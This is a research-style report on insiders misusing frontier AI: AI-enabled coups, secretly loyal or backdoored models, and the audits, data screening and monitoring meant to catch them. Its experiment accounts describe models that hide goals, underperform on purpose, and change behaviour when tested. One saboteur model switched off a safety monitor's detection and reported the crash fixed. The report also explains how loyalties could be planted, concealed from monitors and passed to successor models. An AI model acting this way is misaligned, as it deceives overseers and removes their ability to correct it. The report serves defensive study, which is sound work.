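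RAND knew of the other dangers when it put theft first, and METR gives another reason for that order in a footnote. A company worried about how its staff use a model can stop that use, which ends the risk of misuse. The risk of theft remains, because the weights still exist and someone could take them. This is a good argument for the order in which companies added protections, but it is weaker when customers already rely on an altered model or an employee has already done harm.

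### Models were too weak to be worth misusing

The people most worried about secret loyalties have said that the models of their day could not carry out the worst versions. In 2025 Davidson told 80,000 Hours that existing systems were not clever enough for a sophisticated loyalty, and that a tester who could try a million inputs would probably expose one. *Secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the same threat, argues that an attacker would gain nothing of value by making Claude 4 Opus loyal, because the model, which Anthropic released in 2025, could not do much to help him. He would do better to wait for a model that could stage a coup, persuade people better than any human can, or pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to build.

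Hadshar similarly told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level forever. In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne still thought that models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme on someone's behalf, though simple backdoors were already feasible.

Some of this is already out of date. The LessWrong essay *Extreme power concentration* cites a British government study in which models were more persuasive than expert canvassers in ordinary conversations, so one of the attacker's three conditions may already hold. Hidden influence over a model is also worth far more to an attacker than it was when people mostly used chatbots to draft emails. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, models now serve military staff on classified networks, support the choice of military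 targets, and write and review large amounts of working software.

Weak models explain only part of the delay. An AI takeover would also require much stronger models than existed in 2015 or 2020, yet researchers were already studying it. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become possible before an AI takeover does. He told AXRP that an AI with hidden goals of its own would have to work out unaided how to pass every safety test, while people planting a loyalty could put a large research effort into it and train the model on the tests it would face. If he is right, weak models were a better reason to postpone work on misaligned AI than work on insider misuse.

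The weakness of earlier models is also a poor excuse for ignoring simpler misuse. Before 2025, an employee could already make fake photographs with an unrestricted image generator, or get help with fraud from a model that never refuses. These harms are less serious than a coup, but they don't require a model capable of plotting one.

### AI began to do the work of AI researchers

Davidson worries about company leaders mainly because AI may replace their staff. He told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of people help develop a model such as GPT-5. Some of them might notice and report an attempt to make it serve one person, but obedient AI systems doing the same work would not. Automated research is also central to the Apollo report and to the plot of *AI 2027*.

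Before turning to coups, Davidson spent years studying how fast AI might improve once it can do AI research, a subject he discussed on an earlier 80,000 Hours episode. That work may have led him to ask who would control the resulting AI. This is an inference from the order of his work, and he doesn't give it as his reason.

Progress in automating AI development better explains why interest in the threat grew in 2026 than why it began in 2025. In April 2025 most of that automation was still a forecast, and OpenAI's figures on how much work its agents do come from the summer of 2026. The general idea was much older, as Bostrom had discussed AI that improves AI in 2014, but it seems to have looked nearer by early 2025.

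### Outsiders could see little

In January 2025, METR complained that companies exposed the public to risks without its knowledge or consent by developing models in secret and announcing them only on release. The same secrecy hampered Stix and colleagues three months later, because a threat model that starts from an employee's permissions is difficult to write when nobody outside the companies knows what those permissions are.

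Still, when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed that it had already had the model for some time, and anyone could have asked what its staff had done with it before the release. Secrecy is probably a better explanation for the early work's lack of detail than for its late start.

No scandal had prompted outsiders to ask about the threat, either. METR cites no case of an employee misusing a model, and in his interviews Davidson argues from past military coups, elected leaders who dismantled democracies, and forecasts about AI. ByteDance's dismissal of its intern had not led to a body of research on insiders. By 2026, after the work had begun, researchers had more incidents to cite. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a case in which xAI's Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering political questions. But in the main real case in Banerjee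 and Aarne's summary, an outsider planted text in public code that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on.

### Politics, trust and dependence

People in the field acknowledge that it is awkward to accuse the head of a company of plotting to seize power. 80,000 Hours calls the topic "spicy" and says work on it could backfire by provoking opposition from people who stand to gain from concentrated power, giving them ideas, or convincing rivals that they must seize power before someone else does. For now, it advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. It also warns that a detailed account of how to seize power would help an ambitious executive more than research on audits would.

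Davidson told AXRP that talk of coups can sound extreme and seem to accuse individuals, so he often prefers the term "system integrity", meaning that a system does what its maker says it does and nobody has tampered with it. Longview Philanthropy warns applicants that others may politicise their work, and refuses partisan proposals.

Some of the difficulty has little to do with embarrassment. Hadshar told Qureshi that auditing models for secret loyalties could make companies less able to check an abusive government, while closer government oversight of companies could help officials who want power for themselves. Researchers who take these risks seriously may reasonably hesitate to recommend anything.

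These sources document the problem for people working on the subject now, but none reports that it kept researchers away before 2025. It probably deterred some, since the same worries would have applied then and there were fewer colleagues to share them with.

There is less evidence on trust. Safety researchers often work at AI companies, have friends there, or need the companies' permission to test unreleased models. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* argues that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tries to gain influence in companies and governments, shape the values of AI systems, and place people who share its concerns in jobs. The essay says outsiders can't easily distinguish this behaviour from that of people who want power for themselves, though it doesn't accuse the community of selfishness. Someone who hopes to make AI safe by getting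 a job close to its training might be slow to see such jobs as a source of danger, but the essay doesn't draw that conclusion and isn't about insider misuse.

The AXRP interview shows how small this field is. The host, Daniel Filan, asks whether a company's head of alignment would be very well placed to plant a loyalty in a model. His example is a researcher he calls a friend of the podcast, and he says twice that he isn't accusing anyone. Davidson thinks the staff who shape a model's personality in post-training would be better placed, ideally with help from the people who test it.

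METR and Apollo both test models for AI companies and rely on their cooperation, yet they were among the first to publish on the dangers of internal use. This is evidence against the idea that dependence on these companies kept people quiet. Dependence may have made other researchers more cautious, but nobody has documented a case.

### A new organisation with time for the question

Part of the reason may simply be that Forethought was new. Davidson told AXRP that Forethought hopes to succeed the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom had directed and that closed in 2024. Forethought published its first large batch of papers in spring 2025, and AI-enabled coups were the first problem Davidson focused on there. The report's timing therefore depended partly on when a group with a broad remit hired people to think about such questions.

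Lamerton's experience supports this. He had been trying to develop threat models himself, and writes that Forethought did it "much better and faster". The Future of Life Institute had offered funding the year before but was still finding out who might use it. In a field with perhaps a dozen full-time researchers, one new group can change what everyone else discusses. Forethought is also trying to enlarge the field. Its *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered newcomers funding, expert advice and introductions if they applied by February 2026.

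A new organisation can't fully explain the attention, because METR and Apollo came to the subject differently. While testing models for companies, they came to think that checking a model before release was too late.

### Was 2025 late?

There is a good case that the attention did not come too late. The researchers who raised the alarm about secret loyalties did so while they still believed that no existing model could carry out a sophisticated one, which gave companies some time to prepare. The earlier work on misaligned AI was also useful. 80,000 Hours notes that alignment audits help against both threats, because they make it harder for a person or an AI to tamper with a model's goals unnoticed. Lamerton's project borrowed its methods from *Sleeper Agents*. A researcher who had tried the same thing in 2020 would have had neither the methods nor a model worth testing, and might have given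 ambitious people the idea several years before anyone had a defence.

The case against is that defences take a long time to build. Longview Philanthropy thinks it plausible that hard-to-reverse steps towards extreme concentration of power could come within five years, and very few people are working on the problem. Some evidence also can't be recovered once a company has deleted a model's weights and training records. Davidson suggested to AXRP that companies deposit a copy of each model's weights somewhere safe, so that examiners with better methods could test it years later.

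2025 seems a reasonable time to have started serious work on coups and secret loyalties. The neglect of ordinary misuse is harder to excuse. Logging what OpenAI's staff asked GPT-4 before its release, and having someone review the logs, would not have required advances in AI or a theory of how a chief executive might stage a coup.

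## How could privileged access to a model become power?

Seizing a country has always taken many people. A dictator needs soldiers to follow his orders, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) bases its argument on this dependence, which gives many people some power even under a bad ruler. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt a coup, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

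In one scenario, AI systems outperform the best human experts at the work that matters for taking power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They can also control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Companies and armies would hand more and more work to these systems for fear of falling behind their rivals. Leaders have to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it, but developers could train an AI workforce to obey one person whatever he asks, so he would no longer have to persuade anyone. He might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Afterwards he could replace his remaining human allies, and workers who went on strike against him would achieve little.

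Forethought acknowledges that all this requires AI far more capable than the models of April 2025. Its argument is about what would happen if such systems existed and institutions came to rely on them.

### Open obedience, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three conditions that would make this kind of coup more likely: AI workforces that openly obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and AI capabilities that only a few people can access.

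AI systems could become openly obedient without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also ask for ethical limits, but managers argue these would hurt productivity. The company ends up with an AI workforce that will do harmful things if they are legal, which may well include planting a secret loyalty in the next model. In another scenario, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put his directives first. Officials resign in protest, and the AI systems take over their work.

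A secret loyalty is useful to an insider when nobody would accept a system that openly obeyed him. An army would not knowingly buy drones that obeyed a software executive, but it might buy them if they passed every test and their loyalty to him emerged only later. Forethought expects such loyalties to be hard to find, especially if the company that built the system understands it much better than the people checking it.

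A company can gain exclusive access to the most capable AI by getting far ahead of the rest, or executives can restrict their company's best model to themselves. The executives could give security or productivity as the reason, and might believe it.

Forethought uses an invented scenario to illustrate how these conditions strengthen each other. An American government project has absorbed all frontier AI development, and its head, Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. An AI adviser that nobody else can use suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him, and the AI researchers do it. Each generation of AI passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside testers don't detect it because the project is so far ahead of them, and the army deploys drones and tanks that run on the project's models. When the president tries to escalate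 a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Researchers who would never report Reeves build secret loyalty to him into the model, and his technical lead hides the result. That loyalty could in turn give him exclusive use of the model's full abilities, even if thousands of people had accounts. The model could do its best work for him while deliberately underperforming for others or giving his opponents bad advice.

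A lot has to go right for Reeves. He has no competitors, his researchers leave without warning anyone, the army depends on one supplier, and no AI system refuses him.

### Counting the AI workers

Forethought estimates that by 2030 a single AI project could command the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. Forethought divides the computing power available to the project by the amount needed for one AI worker, then adjusts for working hours.

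| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to match one human brain, in operations per second | 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ |
| Copies the project could run at human speed | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Hours worked per year, compared with a person (8,760 ÷ 1,800) | 4.9 times | 4.9 times |
| Equivalent human workers | About 5 million | About 50 billion |

The high estimate is 10,000 times the low one, entirely because of uncertainty about the brain. Multiplying the number of copies by the computing per copy gives 10²³ operations per second in both columns, so the calculation in effect assumes a fixed amount of computing. If training and customers took nine-tenths of the project's computing, both estimates would fall by a factor of ten. The adjustment for hours has a much smaller effect.

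The most important assumption is that AI will do as much useful work per operation as a brain does. Forethought includes this in its description of the AI it is discussing rather than deriving it from a trend. The estimate therefore shows how many workers a project would have if such AI existed by 2030, but not that it will exist.

A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops could do a person's month of thinking in a day. But the same computing power would run fewer such systems, so the extra speed would not increase the total amount of work done. Greater skill would increase it, and Forethought cites research in which exceptional workers were 25 times as productive as the median worker.

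Forethought also cites a figure of about 20 million people working full-time in research and development worldwide. The low estimate of AI workers is a quarter of that, and the high estimate is 2,500 times as large. Even the low estimate is far more than an executive would need to replace his staff. Hundreds of people help develop a frontier model, and a thousandth of the low estimate would be 5,000 workers. The quality of the AI workers would limit him long before he ran short of them.

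### How far the agents had got by late 2026

The best public evidence on the quality of AI agents' work comes from OpenAI, which reported in November 2026 on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of these unaided in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but, as Udinmwen reports, failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference (running a finished model to answer users).

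Spending has grown even faster. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times the mid-August figure. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a growth rate that would produce a fourfold increase in two months.

These agents are not yet equivalent to the workers in Forethought's calculation, who match a person hour for hour. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that OpenAI's figure measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails counts as a full day, so the figure does not show that OpenAI's research staff has in effect quadrupled.

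OpenAI could not yet operate without its researchers. The company said in September that people still set its research priorities and decide what to scale up and deploy. But it also says it has met its goal of building an automated research "intern" and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules and for companies to slow down voluntarily.

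Partial automation could weaken the check that colleagues provide well before AI replaces them all. OpenAI's agents do best at checking training runs, and a person doing that work might notice something odd going on. If an agent takes over the job with instructions to look only for technical faults, the company unintentionally loses a possible witness.

### Unreleased models and the cryptography findings

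On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This is the clearest public example so far of what a company can learn before anyone else does. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but both are hurrying to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

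This capability was exclusive, and there is no sign that anyone misused it. The companies told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to both internal and commercial models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Including internal models suggests that the companies think the danger can begin before customers get access.

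For some time, a few people knew about flaws that were unknown to the owners of the affected systems. The companies are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell how long this lasted. Such a finding is also easier to take out of the company than a model, because an employee who understood the mathematics could still remember it after the company revoked her account.

The statement is more reassuring about rival companies, because two of them made such discoveries separately and neither could be sure of being the only one to know. Forethought accepts that a coup is much harder when several groups have comparable AI and can keep each other in check. But it expects the number of such groups to shrink, because the cost of developing a frontier model has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and governments may merge projects for security. Automated research could also turn a short lead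 into a long one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring as much progress as three recent years did in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. A company four months ahead would then have an advantage something like ChatGPT's over GPT-2.

Forethought also lists trends in the other direction but considers them weaker. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year, so smaller groups can often match a frontier model a year or two later. In one dataset, more than twenty groups trained models near the frontier after 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. Someone could also steal a leading model and end its owner's monopoly.

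In December 2026, rival AI companies still look like a serious obstacle to anyone who wants to dominate a country through a technical lead, though they do much less to prevent misuse inside one company. OpenAI may know roughly how good Anthropic's best model is, but it cannot see what Anthropic's chief executive asks that model to do.

### Where would the soldiers come from?

The argument that executives could seize power seems weakest on military force, because an AI company has no army. Forethought describes four ways to take power with military AI. A head of state or commander could order openly obedient weapons to carry out a coup, a developer could use weapons secretly loyal to it, someone with far superior hacking ability could take control of the weapons, or a company could secretly build its own force.

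Every route except the secret build-up requires the state to have already deployed fully autonomous weapons. In 2025 Forethought thought that existing systems were neither autonomous nor common enough for a hacker to use in a coup. The secret build-up avoids that problem but needs factories, materials and storage. Forethought replies that a factory for ordinary drones or robots might switch quickly to weapons. It also cites a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from about $18 an hour to below $1 once production expands. But weapons production at a large robot factory would still be hard to hide from suppliers, neighbours and inspectors, even with a capable model's help.

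Unlike an executive, a president already commands an army and can give a respectable reason for wanting its AI to obey him. He could also use AI to write better propaganda and search for loopholes in the constitution, which would help with the slower kind of takeover, in which an elected leader weakens the courts and legislature. An executive could offer to help with this, but he would then depend on a politician who might betray him, and the plot would again need human cooperation.

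### Power that builds up unseen

Stix and colleagues describe a route to power that begins inside the company and needs no weapons at first. They assume that a company uses its best model to improve its AI software, that the improved model does the same work better, and that the cycle repeats. Outsiders have usually noticed big advances partly because those advances required a lot of new hardware. If progress comes from software alone, there may be no such sign.

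Their example uses an estimate that software improvements already cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. If AI raises the yearly improvement from threefold to ninefold, the company makes what is now a year's progress in six months, because 9 to the power of one half is 3. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would take a 27-fold improvement each year and compress a year's progress into four months.

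In one scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. They start using it for their own ends, either deliberately or through gradual drift from a project that began innocently. The model writes persuasive material, finds people's psychological weaknesses and plans complicated schemes. Ordinary corporate wrongdoing needs intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, but here the model does the intermediaries' work. Meanwhile, the company might outcompete firms in almost any industry, with regulators too slow to respond and no human workforce that could strike. Governments might come to depend on the company's advice, which would give its leaders political power even if they had not sought it.

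The scenario plausibly explains how outsiders might miss the early stages, but it explains less well why colleagues would. Rapid AI research uses a lot of computing power that other teams in the company want, and somebody has to approve the budget. The trusted researchers are also a danger to the executive, because each of them has to wonder whether the executive will still need them once the model can do their jobs, much as the plotters in Bostrom's example have to wonder who will be shut out next.

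Colleagues who notice secrecy may not recognise it as a sign of misuse, because there can be a very good reason for it. Restricting access to the cryptography findings was responsible, but the same kind of restriction would also help an executive with something to hide.

In 2026, outsiders know something about the pace of automated research at OpenAI because the company chose to publish the figures. That is better than the complete silence in the scenario, but disclosure depends on the goodwill of the people the figures might embarrass.

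### Would the model refuse?

People asked to help with a coup may refuse on moral grounds, and a company can try to make its models do the same. A model that reliably refused would restore part of the protection that human staff provide. But much of the work involved in a coup looks innocent. Forethought notes that lobbying is legal and that a defender has to find a security flaw before fixing it. A plan may also be visible only across many conversations, each harmless by itself.

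Insiders can also switch to a helpful-only model, which would not refuse. Technical staff often retrain models for their research, which can remove the refusals, intentionally or not. In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post announcing the Forethought report, one reader suggested that companies might never need to make a helpful-only model, and someone replied that this was plausible. A company could make models useful to its staff without removing every refusal, retrain one for a particular safety test when necessary, and delete its weights afterwards. An ambitious insider would then at least have to create the unrestricted model himself, which takes time and leaves records.

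The discussion also covered the danger to the plotter, since an AI that seems loyal might take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious executive, but perhaps not an executive who believed that a rival was about to attempt the same thing.

### What each kind of insider could do

An ordinary employee, a senior engineer and a chief executive would face very different obstacles. The comparison below is a judgement based on the usual powers of each job and the models of late 2026.

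| | Ordinary employee | Senior engineer | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A staff account on internal models | Also training code or data, and perhaps helpful-only versions | Whatever he can order others to provide, plus money and contracts |
| Most realistic misuse | Fraud, trading on secrets, snooping | Hacking a rival, small changes to a model | Slanting the company's products, spying on critics, escaping his board |
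| Most likely to notice | Whoever reviews the usage logs | Colleagues who review her changes | Senior staff, board members, whistleblowers |
| Main obstacle to a coup | Lacks almost everything needed | Cannot decide who deploys the model or keep others from retraining it | Lacks armed force and needs many people's silence |

The employee is the least likely of the three to threaten a state and the most likely to want something simple, such as money. She could have a model look for flaws in a bank's software and sell what it found. She could also trade shares on news of an unannounced discovery, without using the model at all. An internal model might be far better than the models on sale at finding something like the cryptographic weaknesses, but it is probably almost no better at writing fraudulent emails.

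Spying on colleagues needs even less ability from the model. An agent that can read a company's code and messages could work out who is looking for another job or talking to a journalist. Any company would call it misuse if an employee did this to a former partner, but a chief executive who does it to his critics can describe it as a search for leaks, which may be partly true. An engineer could more easily spy on competitors with access to a helpful-only model.

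The executive is better placed than an engineer to influence politics because he controls what the public uses. A slight slant in a chatbot's answers could reach more voters than any employee could on her own. He could also reserve the best model for planning a campaign, or offer it to a candidate he liked before the other side could buy anything as good. An engineer might introduce a slant secretly, but she could not be sure it would survive the next round of training.

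A chief executive could use a superior model to win control of the company. In a dispute with his board, he could use it to prepare his case, search the company's charter for loopholes, and predict which directors would give way. Employees' threats to resign would also carry less weight once AI could do most of their work. He wouldn't need autonomous weapons or a long lead over other companies to win, and winning would remove some of the people best placed to stop him from trying anything larger. Forethought recommends that companies train their AI not to help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders.

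## Could an insider plant a secret loyalty, and would anyone find it?

If a chatbot always praises one politician, anyone who asks it about politics often enough will notice. A secret loyalty could be much harder to spot, because the model might behave normally for months and help its principal (the person or body it serves) only when an opportunity came up, in a way nobody had specified in advance.

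### Backdoors and loyalties on one scale

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* sorts secret loyalties by two properties. *Activation breadth* is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. It is narrow if the model responds only to a particular phrase, and wide if the model looks for a chance to help its principal in every conversation. *Action breadth* is how freely the model can choose how to help. It is narrow if the attacker fixed a single action during training, and wide if the model uses its own judgement.

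An ordinary backdoor is narrow in both respects. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) gives examples of the other combinations, which worry him more.

| | The attacker fixed the action | The model chooses its actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | Ordinary backdoor: a set phrase makes the model write insecure code | When the model notices that it is doing alignment research, it sabotages the work and tries to make the next model loyal too |
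| **Wide activation** | Whenever a task would benefit the principal, the model complies and skips its usual refusals | The model looks for opportunities all the time and takes any action it thinks it can get away with |

Banerjee also includes a model that drops its refusals for anyone who gives the right password. Such a model might suit an insider who expects to lose access to helpful-only models.

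Joe Kwon, the first author of the position paper, explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that someone who plants a backdoor chooses both the trigger and the response, so the model only has to learn to connect the two. A broad loyalty instead gives the model a goal. To pursue it, the model has to identify its principal and what he wants, recognise a good opportunity, judge whether anyone would notice, and pick a suitable action. Researchers have so far built only narrow loyalties.

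### What has to go right for the attacker

Banerjee argues that a planted loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold. Training has to instil the loyalty the attacker wanted, the model has to keep it hidden, and the model has to be capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to act on it.

Training often teaches a model something the trainer didn't intend. In one experiment, researchers trained models only on examples of insecure computer code, and the models went on to endorse violence and argue that AI should enslave humans. Banerjee imagines an attacker who wants Claude to behave normally except on subjects such as sanctions and the Korean peninsula, where it should nudge people towards Kim Jong Un's view. The model might instead learn to support dictators in general, which would expose the attack. Banerjee doubts that this problem will stop attackers, because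 in two recent experiments the planted tendency didn't spread beyond what the researchers intended. But both experiments planted something far simpler than a standing commitment to one person's interests.

It isn't clear what such a commitment would involve. As *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out, the model would have to decide whether to follow the principal's orders or his values, and what to do when he changed his mind or wanted two incompatible things. A principal who handed power to such a model would have to trust that it had understood him. The same essay suggests that many attackers would accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

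Banerjee is least sure about the concealment condition. A human spy can think in private and pass notes to accomplices, but many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company can have people and other models read it. The company can also prevent a model from keeping private notes or sending unmonitored messages to other agents. Banerjee compares a model under this monitoring to a spy permanently connected to a brain scanner while a team watches for suspicious thoughts.

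He expects the advantage to shrink as models improve, and there are already signs of this. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour during them, and that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish a company's ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

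Banerjee thinks a catastrophe would require a model that can automate AI research, persuade people better than any human can, or direct machines such as robots. Any one of these abilities would be enough, and he expects automated research to come first.

An insider with modest aims has an easier task, because a simple backdoor doesn't require a clever model or a subtle understanding of anyone's interests. A general political slant is also easy to train into a model, but Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying kind of tampering because standard tests can detect it fairly easily.

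### Loyal models that train their successors

AI companies replace their models often, so anyone who plants a secret loyalty has to plant it again in the next model, or get the current model to do so, as Nathan Reeves does in Forethought's scenario.

How realistic this is depends on how much of the work AI already does. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At frontier companies, AI agents now write most of the research code, generate and filter training data, and supply some of the feedback that shapes new models. The companies expect to be able to hand over the rest between 2027 and 2028. Pistillo and colleagues are concerned that misaligned agents could corrupt their successors, and an agent with a planted loyalty could do so in the same ways.

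Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI can plant the loyalty for them. He thinks planting a durable loyalty will probably be too hard for one researcher alone, but that an AI research agent could do most of the work on her instructions. The loyalty would also have to survive the legitimate training that followed, so the model would have to resist correction, which AI researchers call being incorrigible. The attacker would have to instil this resistance as well as the loyalty, and auditors could look for it too.

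The need to reach the next model also gives defenders an opportunity. Kwon notes that a loyal model could help its principal in many small ways, such as slanting a recommendation or leaving out a fact, but that it can reach its successors through only a few places, including the training data, decisions about how to build the next model, the weights, and the documents that set out how the model should behave. A company could concentrate its monitoring there. It could also give a model a simulated training project and see whether it tries to interfere. But many of the monitors are AI models too, and an earlier disloyal model may have helped to train them.

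### Where tampering could enter

An insider could attempt a narrower change today, without automated researchers. Banerjee and Aarne consider training data, in both pre-training and post-training, the most important route for making one. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds the human feedback used in training, the instructions a model receives, the weights themselves, and the audit meant to catch the change.

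All of these routes go through systems that the company controls, so it might later identify the culprit from logs, old versions of files and earlier copies of the weights. If a goal arises by accident, there is no tampering for those records to show.

### Screening the training data

A simple backdoor needs very little malicious training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in both a small model and one more than twenty times larger. Kwon expects a broad loyalty to need much more, because the model has to learn about the principal, his interests and how to serve them in unfamiliar situations. Adding more data gives a filter more chances to catch some of it.

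But the material may look innocent. Kwon describes an experiment in which a model with a fondness for the United Kingdom answered questions on unrelated subjects. The researchers removed every explicit reference to the country from the answers and trained a different model on them. That model also became fond of the United Kingdom, and even an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked could not prevent this. Fondness for a country is very different from a plan to serve its government, and Kwon says it is an open question whether a strategic loyalty could spread in the same way.

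*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested models with actual secret loyalties and found that auditors who could only converse with the models rarely detected a narrow loyalty, but an AI monitor that screened the training data could pick out planted examples. A company therefore has good reason to keep all its training data and have it screened by someone who did not prepare it.

### Auditing games

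Researchers test alignment audits with a game in which one team trains a model with a hidden goal and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues introduced this format in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden goal was reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to get high scores in training), and they also trained it to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that four teams with differing access investigated the model and three found the hidden goal.

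The training data again helped auditors, who identified the goal after finding the data that had implanted it. A company auditing its own model can search that data, but customers and outside testers usually can't. In a later game run by Taylor and colleagues (2025), conversation alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the Marks game, and described the results in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early theories. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The researchers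 had developed the agents on this game, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

In a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 hidden behaviours in four ways each, which gave them 56 models. One behaviour is a secret loyalty to Russia, whose interests the model subtly favours in policy discussions. Another resembles a loyalty to a company's staff, because the model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

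Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator question each model and submit ten guesses about its hidden behavior. They counted an attempt as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58% with the best tool, which gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22% across all tools.

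The right tool sometimes made a large difference. The investigator rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers through ordinary questioning. With a tool that had the tested model write the user's side of a conversation, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on some versions, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. But the investigator also ignored useful tools and followed false leads. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. However, a real audit is harder because the auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

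In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of the saboteurs switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported that it had fixed the problem.

A human auditor working with an automated testing system sorted all five models correctly within two hours. The automated system alone identified only one of the three sabotaging models. It had found clear evidence against the other two, but averaging its results over thousands of conversations hid it. The auditor found that evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

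These saboteurs were easier to catch than a well-made secret loyalty would be, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide from auditors and one mentioned its hidden goal in its written reasoning. Still, the experiment shows that a few hours of a skilled person's attention can help a great deal, which matters for companies that are handing their reviews over to AI.

### Looking inside the model

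Interpretability might reveal a loyalty that the model never acts on during tests. Kwon argues that a broadly loyal model has to consider its principal's interests even when it decides to do nothing, and that this may leave traces in its internal activity or written reasoning. Researchers could also check whether a model represents one person differently from comparable people. But models contain a lot of information about famous people anyway, so a detailed internal representation of a president is not evidence of loyalty to him.

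The results so far are mixed. Interpretability was among the most useful tools in Anthropic's automated version of the Marks game, but in *AuditBench* the best conversational tools outperformed every interpretability tool. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a way to read knowledge that a model withholds, but reports that training can teach a model to evade it. The paper recommends using the method alongside other checks.

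*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the auditor to know what triggers a behaviour. The auditor trains the model on examples that openly show the suspected behaviour, but lets only a small part of its adjustable weights change, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour learns to show it openly with less training than a model that doesn't.

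The researchers tried this on a version of Qwen, a Chinese model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When they let 5% of the weights change, the model's score for this behaviour was 64% of its score when all the weights could change. They repeated the test with angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search of the model had not turned up, and the figure was zero for both.

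An auditor might be able to test for loyalty to a particular person in the same way, but Kane and colleagues did not try this. They distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from the original model, but the model that favours Russia was not among them. They also have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. An outside auditor would need the company to allow some training of the model, and would still have to guess what to look for.

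Because any of these checks might fail, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, in which the company monitors the model in use and blocks harmful actions as they happen. Good monitoring might limit a secretly loyal model to minor actions that benefit its principal. It would offer less protection if the insider could also tamper with the monitor.

### Is a loyalty easier to defend against than misalignment?

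Banerjee gives five reasons for thinking that secret loyalties are "strictly easier" to defend against than misaligned AI. "Strictly" is too strong, because an insider who knows which tests to expect can keep revising her work until the model passes, as the essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* warns. The five reasons are still worth taking seriously, though some are much stronger than others.

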